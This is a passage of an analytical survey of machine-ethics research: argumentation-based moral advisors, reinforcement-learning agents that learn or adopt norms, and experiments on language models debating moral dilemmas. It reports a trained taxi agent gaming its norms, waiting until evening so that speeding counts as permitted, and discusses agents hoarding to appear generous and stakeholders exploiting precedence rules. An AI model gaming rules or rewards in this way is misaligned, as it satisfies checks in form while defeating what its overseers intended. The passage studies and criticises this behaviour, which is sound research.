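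The explanation accurately describes how the advisor reached its answer, but it gives no reason for the precedence rule. The user might also wrongly conclude from the third step that the law required the speaker to report the threat. No legal norm in the example requires this, and the only norm in favour of reporting came from the user.

### Agreement or adjudication?

Liao and colleagues describe the advisor's results as moral agreements among stakeholders. "Agreement" is a reasonable word when all the accepted sets are compatible before the third method is applied, because no one has had to rank the stakeholders. For instance, if smoke appears in a hospital and every stakeholder's norms recommend sounding the fire alarm, the advisor only reports what they all want.

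The third method is closer to a court ruling. The manufacturer still wants to collect data without permission, and the user still wants privacy, but the advisor overrules both. Their avatars don't change their norms in response to the arguments, and nobody asks the stakeholders whether they accept the result.

Who writes the precedence rules therefore matters. Liao and colleagues assume that the rules are given, and say only that their source depends on the field of application. They describe the rules as selecting the stakeholder with the most relevant expertise. Expertise could settle whether a recorded sound is a gunshot. It is less clear that the law has more expertise than a user on how much privacy the user should give up, and a rule that favours the law here gives it authority over the user.

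Liao and colleagues compare the problem to disputes between countries, none of which ranks above the others. In international law, each country has its own code for cross-border cases, but the advisor has a single set of precedence rules, so whoever writes them has a power that no country has. A regulator could write the rules, or the stakeholders could negotiate them, perhaps using one of the voting or bargaining methods that societies can use to choose between moral criteria. Liao and colleagues also consider giving users a switch that turns the advisor off. This would let a user escape every ruling, including one that protects other people.

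When the advisor stops also affects whose norms prevail. For sensitive applications, Liao and colleagues suggest that stakeholders might accept the first result that contains no dilemma, so that nobody takes precedence unless strictly necessary. A self-driving car might instead go through as many stages as it has time for, because the number of candidate sets can grow exponentially from one stage to the next. Liao and colleagues generally expect later stages to give better recommendations.

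### Could stakeholders game their norms?

Some tricks that work in a moral dialogue fail here. Stakeholders don't report utilities, so they can't exaggerate them. Submitting the same norm ten times doesn't help either, because one successful attack has the same effect as ten.

But permissions outrank obligations no matter who issues them, and stakeholders can exploit this. Suppose the manufacturer adds a norm saying that a device that collects data may leave its users' privacy unprotected. When the advisor puts all the arguments into one graph, this permission defeats Privacy. Nothing then attacks Collect, which defeats Comply, so the dilemma disappears and the only accepted obligations are Collect and Report. An advisor that stops here would tell the speaker to collect data without permission, before the GDPR argument or any precedence rule could prevent it.

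If the advisor went on to combine the norms, the dilemma would return, and the precedence rules would then resolve it in favour of the law. But privacy would stay defeated, because precedence rules rank only arguments of the same kind and so could not place the user's obligation above the manufacturer's permission.

A stakeholder might also describe the situation so as to trigger a precedence rule that favours it. If the manufacturer's norms take precedence in a technical emergency, it could supply a constitutive norm by which ordinary faults count as emergencies. Liao and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring that the advisor be able to accept the classification and the resulting precedence before it takes that precedence into account. So if another stakeholder's classification defeats the manufacturer's, the manufacturer can't use the precedence it would have gained to reverse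 the defeat. But the manufacturer's classification stands if nobody supplies a rival, and if two classifications attack each other, each can survive in a different accepted set.

Liao and colleagues also rely on publicity as a safeguard, since stakeholders can scrutinize each other's norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues that this openness may force stakeholders to reveal sensitive information that others can use against them, which gives them an incentive to supply as few norms as possible. In the smart speaker example, for instance, the GDPR argument depends on the manufacturer's own norm about what counts as doing business in Norway. If the manufacturer had left that norm out, it would still have lost the argument over data collection, but the advisor would not have told the speaker to comply with the GDPR.

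Liao and colleagues support their design with worked examples and proofs, including a proof that no accepted set contains two incompatible obligations. They report no trial with real stakeholders or a working device, and they leave open under what conditions each method is guaranteed to resolve every dilemma.

### Pinocchio as a learner

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, which Jiminy co-author Leendert van der Torre supervised, implements part of the design in software. It combines the Jiminy advisor with two earlier systems for training agents by reinforcement learning. Alcaraz calls the result π-NoCCHIO, where π is the usual symbol for a learned policy.

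He changed the original advisor for several reasons. It has to build and evaluate its arguments while the device is running, which can take too much computing power. It also chooses among actions before their consequences are known, so an action that looks permissible now may lead to a situation in which every option breaks a more important norm.

In π-NoCCHIO, the avatars instead judge the situation that results from each action during training. They debate one norm at a time, arguing over whether it applies or the circumstances create an exception. Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt. The law's avatar replies that the exemption lapses when there is a parking space nearby. If there is one, the norm applies again, and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

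The program uses the grounded extension for these debates. If it leaves the norm undecided, a fixed order of stakeholders breaks the tie, and if that fails too, the norm doesn't apply. This is cruder than the original advisor's context-dependent rules.

The learner estimates both the reward and the number of violations that each action will eventually lead to. It first narrows the choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In an example from the thesis, a taxi wants to pick up a customer where the speed limit is 50 km/h:

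| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive to a parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If it subtracted a penalty for each violation from the reward instead, a large enough reward could always make a violation worthwhile.

After training, the developers can remove the avatars from the taxi to keep the stakeholders' arguments private, which partly addresses the worry about sensitive information. However, other stakeholders can then no longer inspect the norms in the deployed taxi. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the avatars to find out which norms applied.

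Alcaraz tested the program in a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, with two stakeholders and three norms: no driving on the pavement, no speeding and no stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi earned a reward of 77, and the most it could earn without a violation was 79. In another version, a simulated human sometimes cancelled the exceptions to the speeding norm, and the taxi learned to obey these interventions. A more tolerant learner, which could accept one expected violation, took a short cut across the pavement for a higher reward.

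These tests show that a learner can follow the verdicts of such debates in a small, simple world. They provide little evidence about whether the debates settle disagreements well, because Alcaraz wrote both stakeholders' norms and arguments himself. He compared only the strict and the tolerant learner, so the tests also don't show whether arguing about exceptions works better than giving the taxi a fixed list of them.

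One result showed that the learner could also game the norms. The taxi company's avatar allowed speeding when a passenger was late, and any passenger in the taxi in the evening counted as late. In a version of the town where waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi learned to wait until evening so that it could speed. It earned the highest possible reward, 140.5, without violating any norms. Alcaraz calls this behaviour norm avoidance and devotes a later chapter of the thesis to ways of reducing it.

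## Learning agents that adopt and spread norms

Alcaraz's taxi learned to follow norms that its designer had written for the stakeholders. In other simulations, agents develop norms themselves through reinforcement learning. These agents don't have to propose or compare whole moral theories, but the design of the rewards can determine which criterion the society follows, much as the choice function does in a moral dialogue.

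### From rewards to rules

In Cha, the framework of Mashayekhi and colleagues, cars learn how to behave at a junction. When a car foresees a conflict that none of its norms covers, it creates a neutral rule, such as "if a car is approaching from the left, I may go". It then keeps one score for going and another for waiting, and updates the score of whichever action it takes:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × reward

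The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest experience counts. If α is 0.1, a crash with a reward of −10 lowers the score for going from 2 to 0.8. The car experiments a lot at first and less each time the same situation recurs. As the gap between the scores widens, "may go" becomes "must go" or "must not go".

The reward depends on what both cars do. If cars on one road usually go, cars on the other road do better by waiting, which makes going even safer for the first group. A small early difference can therefore grow into a norm. Cars also pass their scores to newcomers with the same goals, so a norm can outlast the cars that developed it. Mashayekhi and colleagues assume the cars report their scores truthfully.

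A norm that arises like this may leave one road waiting indefinitely, so Cha adds a form of guilt. A car with the right of way compares its total cost so far, such as time spent waiting, with the other car's. If the other car's cost is higher by more than a threshold c, the first car lowers its score for going by

β × (other car's cost − own cost − c)

where β measures how prone the car is to guilt. Suppose β is 0.5, c is 10 seconds and the other car has waited 12 seconds longer. The score for going then falls by 1. If going started at 3 and waiting at 1.5, the car gives way after two such encounters.

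Mashayekhi and colleagues report that in simulations Cha can improve both total gains and fairness, measured by maximin. However, the guilt formula compares only two cars at a time, so a car may give way to one that has waited longer than itself while a third car, which has waited longest, gets no help.

### When has a norm emerged?

Researchers usually say that a norm has emerged when a set share of agents, often 90%, follow it. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) point out in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* that most such studies concern implicit norms, which exist only as patterns in agents' behaviour. Different groups of agents may then follow different norms, and agents may disagree about which norm prevails. Agents store explicit norms as rules and reason about them, so researchers can instead count how many agents have adopted a rule.

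Neither count shows why the agents behave alike. If every car brakes in front of a wall, 100% of them follow the same rule, but each would brake even if it were alone on the road. To establish that a shared behavior is a norm or a convention, researchers would also have to show that it depends on what other agents do or expect.

### Explaining a violation

*Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) studies agents that decide whether a phone should ring or stay silent. Their decisions affect the phone's owner, the caller and anyone nearby. Each agent stores up to 30 rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring", and the reward it expects from following each one. When rules conflict, the agent adds up the expected rewards for each action, giving more weight to rules that have predicted rewards accurately.

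The agents also invent rules with a genetic algorithm, which combines successful rules and randomly adds or removes conditions. For example, the algorithm may shorten "if a friend calls and the call is urgent, ring" to "if the call is urgent, ring". If the broader rule predicts rewards more accurately, it can replace the narrower one.

Other agents can sanction an action they disapprove of, which lowers its reward. In one version of the system, an agent can first explain itself by listing the norms that supported its action. In the paper's example, Alice's phone rings during a meeting with an urgent call from a family member. Bob's agent knows only that she broke the norm against taking calls in meetings, and would sanction her. Alice's agent replies with two norms, one for taking urgent calls and one for taking calls from family. Charlie's agent follows the first norm but not the second,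 so it weighs only the urgent-call norm against the meeting norm, and accepts the explanation if the urgent-call norm has the higher value.

This is a very short argument, because the listener can accept or reject the reasons but can't reply with its own. The listener also considers only norms it already follows, so an explanation can excuse an action but can't persuade the listener to adopt a new norm. Agents change their norms only later, as they learn from the rewards and sanctions.

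Agrawal and colleagues compared agents with and without explanations, as well as agents with a fixed set of norms. Agents count only their own payoffs in "selfish" societies, only other agents' payoffs in "considerate" societies, and everyone's payoffs equally in "pragmatic" societies, as the utilitarian criterion does. A mixed society contains all three types of agent. The table gives each society's average payoff, weighted as its members weight payoffs, and the share of actions that the affected agents regarded as complying with norms.

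| Society | Payoff: fixed norms | Payoff: no explanations | Payoff: explanations | Seen as compliant: no explanations | Seen as compliant: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 0.68 | 1.21 | 1.94 | 56% | 89% |
| Selfish | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 49% | 68% |
| Considerate | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.93 | 70% | 77% |
| Mixed | 0.67 | 1.12 | 1.76 | 58% | 78% |

Explanations helped in every society, including the selfish one, where they didn't improve the norms. With or without explanations, agents there adopted the same two norms at the same rates: ring for urgent calls, and ignore casual calls from strangers. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the selfish society's higher payoff to neighbours accepting the explanations.

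In the pragmatic society, the agents with explanations settled on a single norm, which 91% of them followed: always ring. It applies even in libraries and meetings. The payoffs that the researchers chose help to explain this result. Without explanations, a ringing phone in a library costs a neighbour 1 unit. With explanations, the neighbour's payoff depends on whether its agent would have made the same choice. Suppose a friend makes a casual call to someone in a library, with one neighbour present. Adding the payoffs of all three people gives these totals:

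| | Neighbour's agent expects silence | Neighbour's agent expects ringing |
|---|---|---|
| The phone rings | 0 | 2 |
| The phone stays silent | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Once the agents expect ringing, it has the larger total, and a neighbour in a library gains 1 unit from the noise. The model thus counts agreement with a norm as a benefit in itself. People plausibly mind an interruption less when they know the reason for it, but a real reader might still be unable to concentrate.

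The benefit may also come more from the facts in an explanation than from the reasons. In an earlier system called Poros, agents shared the whole context of their decision, such as who was calling and how urgent the call was, and others judged whether they would have done the same. Agrawal and colleagues found that after 3,000 steps, agents regarded 74.25% of actions as compliant under Poros, about the same as the 73.77% under their own system, which used explanations. With explanations, agents revealed about 20% less of the context and could choose their actions about 50 times faster.

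Morris-Martin and colleagues propose giving reasons a larger role. In their framework, an agent can ask for a change to the norms, for instance because following them causes conflict or because breaking them repeatedly turns out to be the rational choice. The agent must describe the context and give its reason, and it can suggest a new norm. Specialised agents then draft a norm and vote on it, and an "Oracle" must give final approval. This is closer to a moral dialogue, since the agents discuss a rule before adopting it. However, this is a position paper, so it offers a design but no evidence that agents would choose good norms.

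### Rewarding help for the worst-off agent

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, object that a norm that maximises the total payoff may be unfair to some agents. They designed RAWL·E, a type of learning agent that receives an extra reward for improving the position of the worst-off agent.

Four agents live on a grid and gather berries. They can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. Eating improves an agent's health, which otherwise declines until the agent dies. An agent's well-being is the number of days it has left to live, given its health and the berries it carries. Woodgate and colleagues used two scenarios with unequal access to food. In the "capabilities" scenario, only tall agents can harvest berries in trees and only short agents can harvest those on the ground. In the "allotment" scenario, each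 agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots have more berries than others.

Each agent uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of every available action. A separate ethics module compares the lowest well-being in the society before and after the agent acts. In the experiments, the agent receives a reward of 0.4 if it raises the minimum and −0.4 if it could have done so but chose another action. The paper's general definition instead penalizes an agent whenever the minimum falls. Since health declines all the time, that definition would often penalize agents for declines they did not cause.

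The only comparison was with ordinary deep Q-network agents that had no ethics module. These agents also received a reward for throwing berries. To avoid giving the RAWL·E agents an obvious advantage, Woodgate and colleagues lowered some of their other rewards:

| Event | Baseline agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throwing a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
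| Raising the lowest well-being | 0 | 0.4 |
| Missing a chance to raise it | 0 | −0.4 |

These numbers reverse the immediate incentives. Suppose an agent can either eat a berry or throw it to the worst-off agent, and throwing it would raise the minimum. A baseline agent gets 1.0 for eating and 0.5 for throwing. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing. RAWL·E agents are therefore likely to learn to share more than baseline agents.

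### The results for RAWL·E

Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps for each society. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is perfect inequality. They measured robustness by how many steps each episode lasted before all the agents died or it reached the 50-step limit.

| Average result | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotments: baseline | Allotments: RAWL·E |
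|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Inequality of berries eaten | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode (steps) | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

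(The prose of the paper gives the baseline total well-being in the allotments as 20.60, but its tables give 51.50.)

The clearest improvements were in the well-being of the worst-off agent and in inequality, which the extra reward targets most directly. Total well-being in the allotments also rose significantly, by about 16%. The differences in the total number of berries eaten and in the smallest number any agent ate were not statistically significant. RAWL·E societies lasted longer, but Woodgate and colleagues call the effect size negligible.

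In this environment, agents rewarded for helping the worst-off also raised total well-being, the utilitarian measure, even though sharing does not raise it directly. A berry adds the same amount to well-being whoever carries it, so throwing one to a poorer agent leaves the total unchanged. The gain must come from indirect effects, such as keeping agents alive to gather more food.

But the experiment doesn't show that maximin works better than the utilitarian criterion, because it didn't test a society of agents rewarded for raising total well-being. We also can't compare the results with those of Agrawal and colleagues, because scores for ringing phones and for gathering berries measure different things. Any reward for generosity might also have helped, whether or not the recipient was the worst-off agent.

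The printed settings also don't fit the reported episode lengths. Agents start with 5.0 health and lose 0.01 per step, so none could die within 50 steps. Yet the average episode ended before step 50, which should happen only if all the agents die. At least one of the settings is probably a misprint.

Among the norms Woodgate and colleagues found was one by which agents with high health and a medium number of berries threw a berry when a neighbour had low well-being. RAWL·E agents used such cooperative norms more often than the baseline agents did (about 42 times against 26 in the allotments), and also learned more general versions, such as "if health is high, throw". The threshold for emergence was 90% of agents, so all the agents in a society of four had to behave alike.

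Another rule on the list was to move when carrying no berries. An agent without berries has nothing to eat or throw, so it would learn this rule even if it lived alone. The agents' neural networks choose actions without using the stored norms, which only describe what the agents already do. In the phone simulation, by contrast, agents use their stored rules to choose an action and to judge one another. RAWL·E agents never give each other reasons, and their only moral sanctions come from their own ethics modules.

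### Judging actions with arguments

Formal arguments can also determine what agents learn. In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, Chaput developed a system in which separate judging agents evaluate each action and turn their verdicts into rewards. Alcaraz worked on an argumentation version of this system as an intern and later used it in his design for the taxi.

The learning agents manage energy for buildings in a simulated power grid. A small version has 20 households, 5 offices and a school. Four judges evaluate each action, one for each of these values: security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability. Each judge has its own graph of arguments for and against the action. The judge removes the arguments that don't apply to the current situation, computes the grounded extension and counts the arguments that remain on each side.

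Suppose two arguments support an agent's action, one that it gave away energy and another that it used less than the average, while one argument opposes the action. One of Chaput's formulas divides the number of supporting arguments by the total on both sides, which gives a reward of 2/3. But the agent may have hoarded energy in the previous step to look generous now, so a designer can add an argument about hoarding that attacks the argument about giving. This leaves one argument on each side, and the reward falls to 1/2. Chaput suggests that designers could discover such tricks by checking which arguments applied at each step, then fix them by adding an attack.

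The learner receives one number, so the system has to combine the four verdicts. Chaput tried three methods. The first takes the average. The second takes the lowest verdict, so that an agent can't ignore one value by doing well on the others. This resembles maximin, but it protects the least satisfied value instead of the worst-off agent. The second method can also hide any progress on the other values if a badly designed judge never gives more than 0.2. The third method therefore picks a verdict at random, with lower verdicts more likely to be picked. With verdicts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, for example, it picks the lowest 75% of the time.

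Chaput also built judges that use logic rules. These judges label each part of an action moral, immoral or neutral, then calculate a score by dividing the number of moral labels by the total number of moral and immoral labels. With these judges, agents judged only on affordability or only on security of supply scored nearly 1, while those judged only on inclusiveness scored about 0.5. With argumentation, agents scored above 0.9 in every scenario.

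These scores don't show that argumentation leads to better behaviour. Each score is the average reward from that system's own judges, so a lenient judge produces high scores. One of the argumentation formulas, for instance, is

min(1, (1 + supporting arguments) / (1 + opposing arguments))

which gives the full reward of 1 whenever there are at least as many supporting as opposing arguments. An action with three of each gets 1 by this formula, but 1/2 by the formula in the hoarding example. The two kinds of judge also had different information. The argumentation judges could compare an agent with the whole society, while the logic judges saw only what the agent itself observed.

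Both kinds of judge can give too little guidance when a rule has a sharp threshold. If an action counts as good only when an agent uses at most 10% more energy than average, an agent that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% gets no credit for improving, whereas a mathematical reward could reflect every small change. Chaput expects people without programming experience to find graphs of arguments easier to understand than logic rules, but did not test this with users.

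Designers supply the reasons in this system, and the learner receives only the resulting number. Each value has its own graph, so arguments about different values can't attack one another. The formula that combines the verdicts settles any conflict between affordability and sustainability. Chaput recognises that this hides moral dilemmas from the learner, and suggests sending it all four verdicts so that users can decide which value matters more to them.

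### Would agents keep a fairness norm?

RAWL·E agents can't remove their ethics modules, but if they could, an agent with plenty of berries might do better without one. Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) studied whether a concern for fairness can survive in a population. Their norm is a version of Rawls's difference principle, and agents sensitive to it are modeled as feeling guilt when they break it.

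The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and learn by fictitious play: each expects the other to act as it has in the past and chooses the best response. A simple model shows how guilt can change the game. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that guilt reduces an agent's utility by g for each unit by which its choice lowers the smaller of the two payoffs, compared with its other option.

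If the other agent cooperates, defecting reduces the lower of the two agents' payoffs from 3 to 0. Defecting is then worth 5 − 3g and cooperating 3, so the agent cooperates if g is above 2/3. If the other agent defects, cooperating would leave the lower payoff at 0 instead of 1, so the agent has no reason to feel guilty about defecting. Sensitive agents therefore want to match what they expect the other to do, and may take some time to reach cooperation.

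Lorini and Mühlenbernd found that high sensitivity to the norm benefits agents in the long term if they have time to reach mutual cooperation. In the simple model, an agent that gets 0 for ten rounds and 3 in every later round would have 15 units after 15 rounds. An agent that gets 1 in every round of mutual defection would have the same total at that point and would fall behind afterward. They also found that cooperation and sensitivity to the norm can evolve together in a population that starts with only defectors.

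This suggests that a fairness norm can survive without an outside authority to enforce it. But in the simple model, mutual cooperation has both the largest total payoff and the highest minimum payoff, so it is the best outcome under both the utilitarian criterion and maximin. The survival of cooperation in such a game is therefore no reason to prefer one criterion to the other.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. The utilitarian criterion ranks all accepted divisions equally because they have the same total, while maximin ranks equal shares highest. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports recent findings that fair behaviour can emerge in this game when agents learn from their own rewards, without outside incentives. Agents that gave more weight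 to past experience and future rewards generally behaved more fairly.

*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives agents in the same game two separate objectives, their own payoff and fairness, whereas RAWL·E adds its moral reward to the other rewards. As pressure on the two-objective agents to be fair increased, the responding player's strategy moved first one way and then the other.

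A player who receives a bad offer in the ultimatum game can refuse it and leave the proposer with nothing, but the low-income agent in the tax example has no such power. If the society moves from the current rules to T2, the theory that maximin selects, the well-paid agent's utility falls from 3 to 2, and it can't expect to recover the loss in later rounds. Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the ultimatum game gives much reason to think the well-paid agent would keep the norm if it were free to drop it.

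## What happens when language models debate moral questions

Most of the learning agents in these simulations adjust to rewards and never give one another reasons. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write arguments and reply to objections in ordinary language. Several research groups have had these models debate moral questions to see whether they agree and how their judgements change. The experiments used models older than today's strongest systems, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

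### Blame in everyday conflicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts from early 2025 on which human commenters disagreed most. The debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each round, a model blamed the author of the post, the other party, both or neither, or said that it needed more information, and explained its verdict in up to two paragraphs. The debate ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds. The researchers told the models that the correct verdict mattered most and that they should not switch to a wrong one just to reach consensus.

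In the parallel version, two models answer at the same time and see each other's answers only before the next round.

| Pairing | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

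(The first three figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

In every pairing, most of the initial disagreements ended in agreement. But GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict, so its debates tended to end with the other model adopting its view. It blamed only the other party in 79–85% of its first-round verdicts, while Claude and Gemini did so in 51–56% of theirs. After debates with GPT-4.1, the mix of agreed verdicts largely resembled GPT-4.1's initial mix. A model that rarely changes its mind has an advantage in these debates, whether or not its reasons are better.

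Gemini gave different verdicts in a debate even before it had read an opponent's argument. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave it the same dilemmas with no debate partner, it blamed only the other party in about 27% of cases, compared with about 51% in the first round of a debate. Its first-round verdict matched its solo verdict only 53–54% of the time, while GPT-4.1's matched 85–87% of the time. The solo instructions were worded differently, and the models answer with some randomness, so the prospect of a debate may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who compared Gemini's solo answers with its final verdicts would wrongly attribute some of this change to the arguments.

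### The effect of speaking order

In the sequential version, the second model reads the first model's verdict and reasons before giving its own. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of the debates ended in the first round. When the order was reversed, about 40% did. When the two models answered independently, they agreed in 66.1% of first rounds, so GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude much more often after reading its answer, while Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often. Gemini behaved like GPT-4.1, and about 90% of the debates in which it spoke second ended in the first round.

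When all three models took turns, almost every debate reached a consensus, but the speaking order could change what they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the debates ended with the models blaming only the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Rad and colleagues found a similar advantage for the first speaker in simulations where agents exchanged only rankings.

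To separate two tendencies behind these results, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the verdicts. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict. Conformity is its tendency to choose verdicts that other agents have already given. Each possible verdict v receives a score

θ + φ + α × R + γ₁ × N₁ + γ₂ × N₂

where θ is the model's general preference for v and φ is how well v suits the dilemma. R is 1 if the model chose v in the previous round and 0 otherwise. N₁ counts how often v came up in earlier rounds, and N₂ counts how often it has come up so far in the current round. The probability of choosing v is proportional to e raised to its score. So α measures inertia, and the two γs measure conformity to earlier rounds and to the current one.

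The table converts these numbers into odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Own last verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a verdict with 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. If another model has just given that verdict in the same round, the odds rise to 9.2 to 4, a probability of about 70%. For Claude, the probability would barely change. GPT-4.1 has both the strongest conformity within a round and the strongest inertia. It readily follows a verdict it reads before giving its own, but rarely changes its verdict afterward.

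DeepSeek-V3.2 had strong inertia, and a verdict from another model in the same round roughly halved the odds that it would choose the same one. The small model Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict most often, at 45%, yet failed to reach agreement in 28–31% of its debates, compared with 8–15% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Frequent changes of verdict don't produce agreement if they move away from the other models' verdicts or keep reversing.

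Instructions also mattered. In one variant, Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models that consensus was as important as correctness. In another, they told each model to prioritize convincing its opponent.

| Pairing | Never agreed: original instructions | Consensus equally important | Convince the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
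| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

According to the paper's text, giving consensus more weight did not raise agreement, but in these figures agreement rose in two of the three pairings. The dilemmas were the same throughout, so agreement depended partly on what the models were told to aim for.

### Do the debaters come to share values?

Two models can give the same verdict for different reasons, so Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication and empathy. To compare two explanations, they divided the number of values that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. Two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, score 3/7, or about 0.43.

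The table covers only debates that began with a disagreement.

| Pairing | Debates that reached agreement: first round → last | Debates that did not: first round → last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 0.345 → 0.453 | 0.286 → 0.304 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.268 → 0.431 | 0.269 → 0.305 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.274 → 0.418 | 0.229 → 0.270 |

Shared values rose by about 30–60% when the models reached agreement, and by less than 20% when they did not. Models that changed their verdict often took up values their opponent had cited first. Claude and Gemini adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty, and GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy.

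The overlap may follow from the verdict, so it doesn't show that the models agreed because they had persuaded one another about values. A model that switches to the verdict that the author did nothing wrong has to defend the author, and its defence will probably mention personal boundaries whatever caused the switch.

The paper's averages support this second reading. Claude and GPT-4.1 had an average overlap of 0.484 across all the rounds in which they agreed. The average was 0.453 when they agreed only after debating, so it must have been about 0.50 when they agreed immediately. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the same calculation gives about 0.42 for immediate agreements, practically the same as after a debate. So models that agreed before reading anything from each other shared at least as many values as models that agreed after arguing. The labels are somewhat uncertain, since a human who labelled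 100 explanations had an average overlap of only 0.53 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Groups that tolerate more harm

Discussion can shift moral judgements even if all the participants are copies of the same model. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and QwQ. Working alone, a model rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies discussed the case for six rounds to try to reach a consensus, and each then gave a private rating.

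The main set of dilemmas asks whether one may harm someone to benefit a larger number of people. Some are personal, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Others are impersonal, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. Groups gave higher ratings than single models in the personal dilemmas, but ratings did not change significantly in the impersonal ones.

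The estimated effect for personal dilemmas was 0.594 on a logarithmic scale, which means the odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high in groups as solo. If 30% of solo ratings were above 4, for example, about 44% of group ratings would be. All six models shifted in this direction, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. The estimates ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

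Human groups show a similar shift. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues that attributes it to greater sensitivity to consequences, not to less respect for norms or less reluctance to act. Keshmirian and colleagues argue that the shift in language models has other causes, which vary by model. Groups of some models seem to care less about breaking norms, while groups of others become more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

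The evidence for tolerance of harm is stronger than the evidence for impartiality. On a questionnaire about harming some people to help others, groups of every model except Qwen 3 agreed with the statements significantly more than the same model did alone. For impartiality, the paper's text reports a significant overall increase, but its table shows significant decreases for GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ and no significant increase for any model. Either the signs in that column of the table are reversed or the claim about impartiality is wrong.

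A third questionnaire varies whether an action has the best consequences and whether it breaks a norm. With all the models combined, approval increased significantly only for actions that had the best consequences and broke no norm. Keshmirian and colleagues take this as a sign of greater sensitivity to outcomes. But a strict rule-follower could also approve of such actions, so the result is weak evidence that groups became more utilitarian.

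The comparison also changes several things at once. A model in a group reads other ratings, has the goal of reaching a consensus, and goes over the case many times. A single copy that reread and revised its own answer for six rounds would have been a useful control. If its ratings rose just as much, repetition alone would explain the shift.

### Debates over scarce hospital care

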